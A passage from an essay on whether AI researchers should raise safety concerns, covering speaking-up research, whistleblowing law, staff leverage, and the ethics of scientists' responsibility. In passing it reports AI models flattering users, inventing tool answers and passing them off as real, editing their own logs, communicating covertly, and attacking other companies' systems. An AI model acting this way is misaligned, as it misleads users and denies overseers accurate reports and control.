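The transcripts make speaking up look less effective than it is, because Noort and colleagues studied only accidents. When a first officer's warning makes the captain climb in time, the aircraft lands safely and the conversation never enters the dataset. Similarly, if a tester's objection quietly delays a launch by a week at an AI developer, outsiders will probably never hear of it.

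Pandolfo and colleagues included near misses as well as crashes in their 45 transcripts. They found that effective listeners acted on a concern or worked out what it meant, while ineffective ones dismissed it or engaged with it only superficially. In 2017, for instance, the crew of Air Canada flight 759 accidentally lined up to land on a taxiway where four aircraft were waiting. They told the controller they could see lights on the runway and asked him to confirm that they could land. He correctly answered that nobody else was on the runway, but they were heading for the taxiway. They continued their approach until a pilot on the ground said over the radio, "He's on the taxiway!", and the controller told them to abort.

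The Air Canada crew noticed something odd and mentioned it to the right person, but they phrased it as a polite question that was easy to answer without investigating. The testers who told OpenAI that GPT-4o felt slightly off had a similar problem. A more senior tester might have been blunter, or a manager might have asked what "off" meant.

A company that launches a model over a tester's objection may have listened carefully and found that the tester was mistaken. Pandolfo and colleagues give a similar example from medicine, in which a junior doctor proposes a wrong diagnosis and the safest response is to reject it.

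Whether junior staff speak up also depends on the subject. *Conflict in intensive care units*, a review of disputes in hospitals, cites research in which 71% of medical trainees would raise a safety threat with a senior doctor, but only 20% would raise unprofessional behaviour. A junior AI researcher may likewise find it much easier to report a failed test than that the head of the team is rushing the tests. On ward rounds, the senior doctor's inclusiveness was the strongest predictor of how safe people felt speaking up.

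### Newcomers lose their nerve

In *Paradise Lost (and Restored?)*, a study of more than 10,000 healthcare workers, Bransby, Kerrissey and Edmondson (2025) found that people in their first year reported more psychological safety than longer-serving colleagues did, which suggests that inexperience does not in itself make people timid. Psychological safety is a person's belief that they can speak up without being embarrassed or punished for it. The newcomers then lost this advantage. In a summary quoted by Roberto (2024), who blogs about management, the researchers say that newcomers then "waited years" to get back to where they had started.

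One proposed explanation for why new staff come to feel less safe speaking up is that colleagues accept ignorance as normal only at first. After a year, asking why the model edits its own logs can sound like an admission of not having paid attention. The decline was smaller in departments where people generally felt safe. According to the CIPD, a professional body for personnel managers, the data came from US workers between 2017 and 2021, so the pandemic may have contributed to the decline. The study also measured how safe people felt, not how often they objected.

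If the pattern holds at AI developers, rapid hiring has an advantage, because at any time many of the staff are still in the grace period when they feel freest to ask questions. But this is also when they know least about whom to ask. A company could make use of this period by asking new researchers, a month or two after they arrive, what has surprised them about how it tests models.

### What software engineers can do about a concern

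The evidence closest to AI research comes from software engineering. In *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people about ethical concerns they had had at work and interviewed 21 of them. Respondents had been writing code for an average of 17 years, and all had done so for at least four. Despite this experience, many had been unable to resolve their concerns.

Engineers' success in raising concerns depended heavily on how much of the business they were questioning. One interviewee reported an apparent fault in software for simulating construction cranes, and the company investigated at once and found a data-entry error. He later objected to rounding off the coordinates of properties in an insurance system because it would have denied some people cover. He proposed a third answer, "maybe", for properties near a boundary. The client told him she didn't care, his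 manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. An engineer at a payday lender objected to payday lending itself and saw no point in raising the concern.

A frontier developer could therefore respond quickly to reports of faulty tests and still ignore staff who object to building the next model. Jacob Coxon raised this broader kind of objection. A tester who finds a model encouraging eating disorders is more likely to get a response, because fixing the fault also improves the product.

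Some engineers changed decisions through the political skill that the senior researcher thought young staff lacked. A researcher who feared that a face-recognition project would lead to surveillance persuaded his managers to switch to a less intrusive task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. He mentioned his ethical concerns but stressed that the team was too small for the original plan. A newcomer might not have known which argument would persuade the managers.

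Seniority also made it easier to move to another project, though the original project usually continued without the person who objected. Management reconsidered after one engineer told a manager that he would have to be fired before he would help rush out an update to hospital software. Resigning had mixed results. One contractor heard that a client had cancelled the project after he left, while another learned that the company had hired someone else.

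Money and immigration status limited what people could risk. One interviewee found it easier to act after his father's death brought him life insurance money. Another described colleagues on H-1B visas, which tie a foreign worker's right to stay in the United States to a job. Workers who lose that job have little time to find another. Being young can make acting harder or easier, since a 26-year-old has had less time to save but is less likely to have children to support.

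Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had concerns, so their study can't show how common these experiences are. Only one interviewee worked for a very large technology company at the time.

Other surveys suggest that software workers have some influence. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 217 practitioners, of whom 123 said their employer's software had ethical problems. Of those 123, 61% felt that the company valued their opinions on the matter. About a quarter of those who answered said they could rarely or never intervene. Sharing views with senior colleagues rarely or never affected the product, according to 27%, so most people who spoke up thought it worked at least some of the time. Answers about influence differed by years of experience, but the statistical test doesn't show whether senior people had more influence.

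Many developers would also do work that troubles them. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a 2024 survey of 421 developers by researchers in Oslo. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, yet 74% said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms. Some of the 74% may have had in mind a security system they considered justified, in which case they were not ignoring their consciences.

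### Shares, exit terms and the right to warn

Staff at frontier developers often receive part of their pay as shares that vest, or become theirs, over several years, and they lose the unvested shares if they leave early. If an employee with $3 million in unvested shares sees a 5% chance of being fired for raising an objection, the expected loss is $150,000, even if the objection is correct. If the objection succeeds, the benefit goes mainly to the model's users.

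Tenure also matters because an early employee whose shares have vested has much less to lose by objecting than someone who joined six months ago. Shares give both of them a reason to hope the launch goes well, which may affect whether they think a problem is worth raising.

Until May 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to disparage the company if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign and risked losing about $2 million, or 85% of his family's wealth, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin-based non-profit that supports AI staff who raise concerns. The group also cites an online post claiming that such agreements had bound more than 500 former employees. OpenAI dropped the policy after it became public.

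In June 2024, Kokotajlo and other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their "right to warn" letter. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal conduct, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and to provide a "verifiably anonymous" way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. Six of the seven signatories whom AIWI names had already left their companies.

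### Official channels and whether staff trust them

OpenAI and Anthropic now publish their whistleblowing policies. OpenAI was first, in October 2024, after a dispute over its exit terms. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, written in December 2025 as Anthropic prepared to follow, found that OpenAI's policy offered few specific protections. Reports went through the legal department, which would also have to defend the company against them. The Information reported in 2026 that OpenAI had since updated the policy. The Information also reported that both companies had lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that such protections could expose trade secrets, although Anthropic openly supported California's law.

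AIWI's *AI Companies*, a comparison made before Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy, found that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral had disclosed little about their own policies beyond the fact that they existed. None of the six companies in the comparison released figures on how many reports staff had made or what had happened to those who made them. AIWI considers such figures the real test of a policy.

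In interviews, AIWI found that many current and former insiders did not know about or understand their company's reporting system. One employee wrote that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected official reports to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A former insider claimed that managers automatically learned who had attended training on the system. AIWI gives no percentages, and people who talk to a whistleblowing charity are probably more suspicious than their colleagues.

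A larger survey by AIWI could provide better evidence. AIWI developed it with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it, and opened it to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Its questions cover what concerns staff could raise, what stops them, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, and a few test for knowledge only an insider should have. AIWI promised a report but does not appear to have published results.

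The survey's privacy terms contradict themselves, which may put off the most cautious employees, such as security-minded engineers. AIWI tells participants that it collects no metadata, but also says that it monitors metadata on how they complete the survey to detect impostors.

People who distrust internal channels can go to journalists. AIWI counted 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders did so anonymously, six of them at OpenAI and five at xAI. In one, staff said OpenAI had cut safety testing of its main models from months to days. In another, OpenAI's security team had reportedly connected a version of ChatGPT to staff messages and email to find out who could have leaked a story. AIWI drew on public reports and did not ask the companies to confirm them.

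### What the law protects

No single law protects every employee who warns about an AI risk:

| Jurisdiction | Who or what the law covers | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the act | Most other research staff, smaller harms, disclosures to the press |
| European Union | People who report breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | Risks that breach no EU law |
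| US federal law | People who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, such as financial fraud | Most AI risks that involve no such wrongdoing |

California's act, which took effect in January 2026, is unusual in protecting some warnings about dangers even when no law has been broken. To be protected, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who made the report.

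The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that harms many distressed users one at a time would probably not meet that definition. The act's special whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A pretraining researcher who discovers a danger may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of lawbreaking.

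The EU's Whistleblowing Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law, and the AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act. In late 2025, the EU launched a secure tool for reporting these breaches. Employees who report a serious risk may be protected even if no other law has been broken, because the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce such risks, and ignoring one may itself be a breach. But the directive offers limited help to an employee in San Francisco, whose dismissal would normally fall under American law.

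Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. Transformer described it as unlikely to pass soon, and AIWI still called it a proposal in 2026. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that the definition of risk in any such law would be crucial. Rules about public health might cover some catastrophes but not, for example, a model that is dangerously good at persuasion.

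Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public may help a little. Nolan points out that the companies must disclose risks to investors in their prospectuses. If a company misled investors about a danger, an employee could report that as a breach of securities law, even if the danger itself was not illegal.

### How much leverage staff have

*Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) argues that individual engineers can seldom change a company's strategy, and that those who protest often resign or lose their jobs while the company carries on. It adds that executives can keep engineers from learning the full scope of their work, so they might never notice the problem. *Global Software Engineering in the Age of GitHub and Zoom* (2021) argues instead that technology workers "wield power" because they are scarce and valuable.

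The record supports both arguments:

| Case | What staff did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chief executive, 2023 | More than 700 of about 770 threatened to leave | The board reinstated Sam Altman within days |
| OpenAI's exit terms, 2024 | Kokotajlo refused to sign and went public | OpenAI dropped the terms |
| Google's censored search engine for China | Jack Poulson sought answers for a month, then resigned | Google ended the project |
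| Microsoft's image generator | Shane Jones warned regulators about violent and sexual images | Microsoft updated some safety features and kept selling it |
| Palantir's work for US immigration authorities | Some employees left | The contract continued |
| Pacing letter, July 2026 | More than 1,300 employees of several companies signed | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, but continued work on stronger models |

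AIWI describes the cases of Kokotajlo, Poulson and Jones, and reports some change at the company in all six of its named cases. But it chose its 22 published cases, named and anonymous, from more than 70, and warnings that led to nothing are less likely to become well known. The companies also had other reasons to change. Politicians and human rights groups criticized Google's search project, and the 2026 training pauses followed incidents in which models attacked other companies' systems.

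Staff had the most leverage in the dispute over Altman. OpenAI could not have replaced 700 people, so their threat to quit was credible. Nearly everyone joined in, which reduced the risk to each of them, and many stood to lose money because the crisis had endangered a planned sale of employees' shares. Staff who wanted to delay a profitable launch would be acting against their own financial interest, and fewer colleagues would probably join them.

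Being hard to replace gives research staff power only if they are willing to stop working. Almost twice as many people signed the 2026 letter as had signed the threat to leave OpenAI, but the 2026 signatories did not threaten to quit.

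## The case for letting researchers concentrate on research

If most research staff cannot change a launch decision, weighing its risks may look like a waste of their time. The critics' opponents go further and argue that a well-run company should not ask them to do it. Their argument has three premises:

1. Researchers produce more when they can give research their whole attention.
2. Judging hazards is a specialism, and people who practise it do it better than researchers would.
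3. Such people work at the company and can stop a launch.

If all three are true, a researcher does not need to weigh deployment risks personally, and the narrow focus that the critics complain about does no harm. Drug companies already work roughly like this. A chemist designs a molecule, toxicologists and trial doctors test whether it is safe, and a regulator can refuse to approve it. Few people would call the chemist irresponsible for concentrating on chemistry and leaving the safety decision to others.

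Leaving launch decisions to every researcher's conscience would also cause problems, so a company needs particular people whose job is to make those decisions. Suppose each of 500 researchers could block a launch, and each had an independent 1% chance of mistaking a safe model for a dangerous one. At least one of them would then block a safe launch more than 99% of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰).

### Age, focus and output

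The evidence for the first premise mostly concerns age, which is at best a rough proxy for concentration. In *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, Packalen and Bhattacharya analysed the text of nearly all biomedical articles published since 1946. According to BioEd Online, they looked for articles that were early to use terms that later became very popular, such as "polymerase chain reaction", a technique for copying DNA. Younger researchers were far more likely than older ones to write such articles.

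The newest scientists were an exception, so the result is a poor argument for hiring people straight from university. Packalen and Bhattacharya also had no birth dates, so they measured age by the years since a scientist's first publication. They studied willingness to use new ideas, including other people's, rather than the ability to invent them. The teams most likely to try newer ideas had a young first author and a more experienced last author. In biomedicine, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last author usually runs the laboratory.

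Older founders seem to do better. Azoulay, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* that the founders of the fastest-growing one in a thousand new US firms were on average 45.0 years old when they started. The result was similar in high-technology sectors, and founders with experience in the same industry succeeded much more often. NBER's *When It Comes to Entrepreneurs, Youth Isn't Everything* puts the average for all 2.7 million founders in the data at 42.

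These findings are compatible because the two jobs are different. To try a new technique, a scientist needs to have heard of it and have time to learn it. A founder has to judge what customers will do with a product, which is closer to deciding on a deployment than to training a model. Bencks's *The Age of Invention* describes a study of 3.6 million US patents that suggests a similar division, with younger inventors relying more on abstract reasoning and older ones on accumulated knowledge. If AI development follows this pattern, a company might do well to have young people do the research and experienced people decide how to use it. However, fast growth doesn't show that a product is safe, since a founder can do very well from one that harms people.

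Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has argued for hiring young researchers. In a 2023 interview quoted in Fortune (2025), he said that a company with short-term goals is right to hire people "with ready experience". For long-term goals, he thought basic skills, creativity and passion mattered much more (Khosla, 2025, in *DeepSeek CEO Wenfeng reveals what he looks for while hiring people*). KrASIA quotes him describing the team as new graduates from top universities, doctoral interns in their fourth or fifth year, and people a few years out of education.

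DeepSeek's models have been very good for their cost, which is some evidence that the approach works. But we can't tell from one company's success how much youth contributed, especially since DeepSeek also chose its recruits carefully and organised them unusually. According to labindex's *DeepSeek Before V4*, an unofficial profile, the research team of a little over 100 people had no ranks below Liang, who attended every group's meetings. The profile also says that DeepSeek almost never hired experienced professionals "before 2025", which suggests that it has since begun to.

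Liang was talking about creativity, and his remarks do not imply that thinking about harm makes people less creative. A speaker quoted by NCWIT, a US non-profit concerned with women in computing, gives three reasons why people expect the young to do better: raw deductive power, energy with few family duties, and freedom from established ways of thinking. Only the second has much to do with concentration, and it is more about raising children than about safety reviews.

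None of this research measures how much work a researcher loses by considering deployment risks. Someone who works 50 hours a week and spends two of them on a model's possible harms gives up 4% of the week. Interruptions can set work back by more than the time they take, so the true loss may be larger. Considering risks may also improve the model, because the same fault often makes a model both less safe and less useful. OpenAI's researchers would have built a better GPT-4o if one of them had asked early on how training on users' thumbs-up ratings would change its behavior.

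### Bridgman and Douglas

The second premise has a long history in debates about science. Percy Bridgman, a physicist and Nobel laureate, argued in 1947 that understanding nature demands everything a scientist has, so "man can dare to accept no handicaps" in attempting it. Douglas (2003), in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists*, reads this as a claim that knowledge is valuable enough for society to excuse scientists from considering how their work affects the world outside science. Politicians, ethicists or the public would consider those effects instead.

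Bridgman thought the consequences mattered. In *Some of the broader implications of science*, he wrote that technology gives people more power over their surroundings and each other, and that "it is up to us" whether they use it well. He also noticed that the interval between a discovery and its application was shrinking, partly because of economic competition. His division of labour depends on that interval, because that is when everybody else can decide what to do with the discovery. At a frontier developer, the interval may be only as long as it takes to give colleagues access to a new model.

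Douglas, a philosopher of science, replied that a job rarely cancels the duties everyone has. Becoming a parent, for instance, adds responsibilities without removing any. Some roles are exceptions. Defence lawyers, for example, may keep quiet about a client's past crimes when other people would be obliged to report them, but only because a rigid legal system gives police and prosecutors the task of uncovering crime. Science has no comparable arrangement for finding the harms that research might do.

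She gives two further reasons. First, people don't value knowledge above everything else, since they wouldn't hand over their children for experiments with toxic chemicals. Second, scientists make many important choices in the details of their work, such as how to classify an ambiguous result, and these may not be visible in the published report, so nobody will think about the consequences if the scientists don't.

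The ordinary duties Douglas has in mind are to avoid recklessness and negligence. A reckless person knowingly creates an unreasonable risk, while a negligent person creates one without realising it but should have realised. Suppose a farmer burns the brush off a field in a dry summer and the fire spreads to a neighbour's land. The farmer was reckless if he knew it might spread and didn't care, and negligent if he never thought of it. A driver who speeds through a city to get an injured person to hospital is neither, because the risk is justified.

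Critics such as Catherine Bracy accuse young AI researchers of something like negligence. If researchers see the danger and carry on, as in Jacob Coxon's account, they would be reckless unless the benefits or the threat from competitors justified the risk. People usually consider recklessness worse than negligence, so the defence that young staff understand the danger does not necessarily help them.

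People judge negligence by asking what a reasonable person would have foreseen. Douglas thinks this is easier to determine for scientists than for most people, because scientists constantly discuss the implications of their work with colleagues. By this standard, inexperience would not excuse a 26-year-old for ignoring a hazard that the whole team talked about, but a researcher of any age would have a good excuse for missing one that no researcher had yet thought of.

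### The night before a release

Suppose a researcher called Nadia is studying how a new model uses a calculation tool. At eleven at night, ten hours before the model's release, she notices that in six of the 40 cases where the tool failed during her tests, the model invented an answer and presented it as the tool's.

On Bridgman's view, Nadia has discovered something interesting and should find out why it happens. She would probably still tell people about it, since Douglas counts sharing important results among the duties scientists accept without argument. But a paper three months later would satisfy that duty, so her role as a scientist doesn't require her to tell the launch team tonight.

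On Douglas's view, Nadia is reckless if she sees that customers may rely on the invented answers and goes to bed without telling anyone, and negligent if she never wonders what the fault could do when a reasonable researcher would have. She could object that the launch team creates the risk by releasing the model, but she helped to build it, and tonight she is the only person who knows about the fault.

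The case also partly supports the second premise. Nadia can't tell how serious the fault is because she doesn't know how customers use the tool. The launch team may know that customers will call it a million times a day and that 2% of calls will fail. Applying her figure of 15% (6 out of 40) to those failures gives about 3,000 invented answers a day. The specialists can judge the risk much better than she can, but they wouldn't know about the fault without her message.

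Neither view obviously requires Nadia to decide whether the launch should go ahead. A ten-minute message with the numbers and an example seems to be all that Douglas asks of her, as long as someone competent reads it in time and can act on it. If the team that receives it has gone home for the day, she has to start phoning people. How much she is personally obliged to do therefore depends on the third premise.

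### Who can stop a launch

At some companies the specialists can only advise. OpenAI's leaders, for example, can override its Safety Advisory Group. Anthropic's record is a more favourable test, because it has recently held models back several times. According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it had held back its Mythos model for four months for safety.

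On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided that the next generation needed better alignment and better security for the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training). He said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring.

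After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, described this wait as an experiment. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days.

These delays may not slow AI development much. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used a forecasting model to estimate that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because the company's other research would continue. If Anthropic kept the 14-day wait in place, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Lifland's group wants a much longer slowdown, and he thought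 the two-to-three-day estimate was slightly too low.

The argument for focus depends mainly on what specialists can do with their time. If 100 people spend six weeks on security and alignment, they do as much work as one person would in nearly 12 years. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from teams that build models to this kind of work. Anthropic had already moved dozens, mainly from pretraining, reinforcement learning and the teams that run finished models.

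That transfer seems to count against the counter-view, because it suggests that Anthropic had too few specialists to make its next model safe enough and that it expects people who build models to be good at safety work. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", including how carefully they train a model. He does not think specialists can remove risk after the researchers have finished.

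Outsiders can't easily check what the pretraining pause involved. In the comments on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that somebody inside would expose a fake pause. That reply assumes that staff watch what the company does with its models and are willing to speak up, which is more than they would have to do if they were left to concentrate on research.

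The delays show that Anthropic can stop itself, but not that a safety specialist there could stop a launch the chief executive wanted. Anthropic (2026) records in its log of changes to its safety framework that since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, and that the trust must approve the reviewers and receive regular briefings. These powers help the trustees learn of dangers but do not let them halt a release. Anthropic also writes there that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate, but this does not oblige it to pause.

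Investors did not punish this particular decision. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, especially as rumours of a breakthrough in code-breaking had circulated over the weekend. The decision would face a harder commercial test if a rival launched during the delay.

### Many hands

A company whose staff all concentrate on their own tasks can miss a hazard, even if specialists have the power to stop a launch. When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to hold any one of them responsible, which philosophers call the problem of many hands. The problem also affects how people act before any harm occurs, because each can assume that someone else is checking.

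Suppose three people review a model's test results, and each would catch 90% of serious faults alone. If they all stay that careful, one fault in 1,000 gets past them. If each relaxes because two others are looking, and catches only half, one in eight gets through, which is more than the one in ten that a single careful reviewer would miss.

People can relax like this for sensible reasons. Imagine that checking takes a researcher one hour, while a missed fault would give every member of the team ten hours of repairs. Skipping the check makes sense if the chance that everyone else also skips it is below one in ten. In a team of two, this reasoning leads each person to skip 10% of the time, so nobody checks in 1% of cases. In a team of ten, each person skips about 77% of the time and nobody checks in about 8% of cases, so the larger team is less safe.

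The GPT-4o update fits this pattern. OpenAI's staff had discussed flattery as a risk, but nobody was responsible for checking for it before a launch. A more recent case may be similar. Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had trained models for months while they had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and that it detected this only after its models broke into Hugging Face. Many people must have worked on that training, but this account does not establish whether any of them noticed something and left it to others.

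People who want researchers to concentrate on research can accept the usual remedy, which is to assign each check to a named person. But a company can assign only the checks it has thought of. Nadia found the invented answers while looking for something else, and no list of duties would have assigned her to look for them.

### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project was a large-scale example of letting researchers concentrate on research. Scientists worked on the physics of the atomic bomb, and the government decided what to do with it. Many of the staff at the main laboratory, Los Alamos, were in their twenties. Richard Feynman, who later compared engineers' and managers' estimates of the space shuttle's reliability, was 24 when he arrived.

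The scientists had begun their work fearing a German bomb. By late 1944 Germany was close to defeat, and Japan was widely known to lack the resources to build a bomb. Yet few people at Los Alamos questioned whether to continue, according to CERN Courier, which describes the work there as a race against the clock. This is consistent with the idea that concentration crowds out other questions, though many of the scientists may simply have wanted to end the war with Japan.

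Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory had more time to think because their main task was largely complete. In June 1945 a group led by the physicist James Franck wrote a report on the bomb's use. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017) recounts their warning that other countries might have nuclear bombs within ten years. The Soviet Union tested one four years later. On that question, physicists and chemists judged a political hazard rather well, which counts a little against the second premise. But the best-known dissenters were not the young staff. Franck was 62, and Leo Szilard, who organised a petition to President Truman in July 1945, was 47.

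In July, Arthur Compton, the physicist who had set himself a limit of 3 in a million for the chance of igniting the atmosphere, asked for a poll of the Chicago scientists. Farrington Daniels, who directed the laboratory, gave the questions to eight section chiefs, and they showed them to some of their staff. Each voter put the number of one option in an envelope. About 250 scientists worked there, and 150 voted (JF Ptak Science Books, 2008). Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported the count to Compton:

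| How to use the new weapons against Japan | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In whatever way is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese representatives present, then a new chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Give a public demonstration, but withhold the weapons from military use | 16 | 11% |
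| Keep them secret and do not use them in this war | 3 | 2% |

So 127 of the 150 wanted something other than the most effective military use. Even if all 100 or so non-voters had preferred the most effective military use, the 127 would have been a slim majority of the laboratory. But the largest group's choice is hard to interpret, because a "military demonstration in Japan" could mean an explosion over an empty bay or over a naval base full of people.

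The poll did not change the outcome. On 1 June, before the poll, a government committee had concluded that the United States should use the bomb as soon as possible and without warning. A panel of four senior physicists, including Compton, had then advised that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August without a demonstration.

Defenders of the division of labour can say that it worked as intended, because the wartime government had information that the chemists in Chicago lacked, and elected leaders should make such decisions in a democracy. That defence is weaker for an AI developer, whose executives answer mainly to shareholders. Both cases also show a limit of the counter-view, which is that researchers who leave the decision to others rely on those people's judgement as well as their power. The counter-view's third premise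 was true in 1945, since some people did have the power to stop, but they chose to go ahead.

### Duties short of full responsibility

Under a middle position, researchers concentrate on research but have a few specific duties. When they find behaviour they can't explain, they report it to a named person the same day. They also record which tests they planned, ran and dropped. They don't have to estimate the harm or decide whether to launch.

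Philosophers have worked out parts of this position. *The moral terrain of science* (Douglas, 2014) distinguishes scientists' minimum obligations from ideals they might aspire to, and the duties of individuals from those of the scientific community. *The collective responsibilities of science* (Politi, 2024) argues that a research group can together meet responsibilities that each member alone would be unsure how to prioritize. If these ideas were applied to an AI developer, each researcher would at minimum have to report risks, while the company as a whole would have to weigh them.

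The duties would take little of researchers' time. If each of 500 researchers sent two reports a week and each report took 15 minutes to write, they would spend about 1% of a 50-hour week on them. Most of the work would fall to the people who read the reports. At 20 minutes each, 1,000 reports a week would be full-time work for about eight people. If only one report in 500 revealed a serious fault, the readers would see two such reports a week among 998 that led nowhere, and could easily miss both. They would need a way to sort the reports and the authority to delay a launch while they investigated one.

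Reporting duties also can't entirely free researchers from thinking about deployment. A model does many odd things in a day, and nobody will write them all down. Nadia needs some idea of what customers do with the answers before she can recognise that an invented calculation is worth reporting and an odd turn of phrase is not. The critics are right that researchers need some appreciation of deployment risk, though a company could teach this much in an afternoon using a few past failures. Reporting duties also wouldn't reduce the barriers to speaking up.

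Douglas argued that scientists who want others to think about consequences for them must let those others into their work and give up some of their freedom to direct it. Anthropic has begun to accept this condition by giving METR, SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture what Amodei calls "employee-like access". His proposed legislation would require every frontier developer to do the same, and would let the government block a model's release as well as its use or training inside the company. If Congress passed it, researchers could rely on someone other than their chief executive to stop a dangerous launch, and outsiders would monitor them as they worked.
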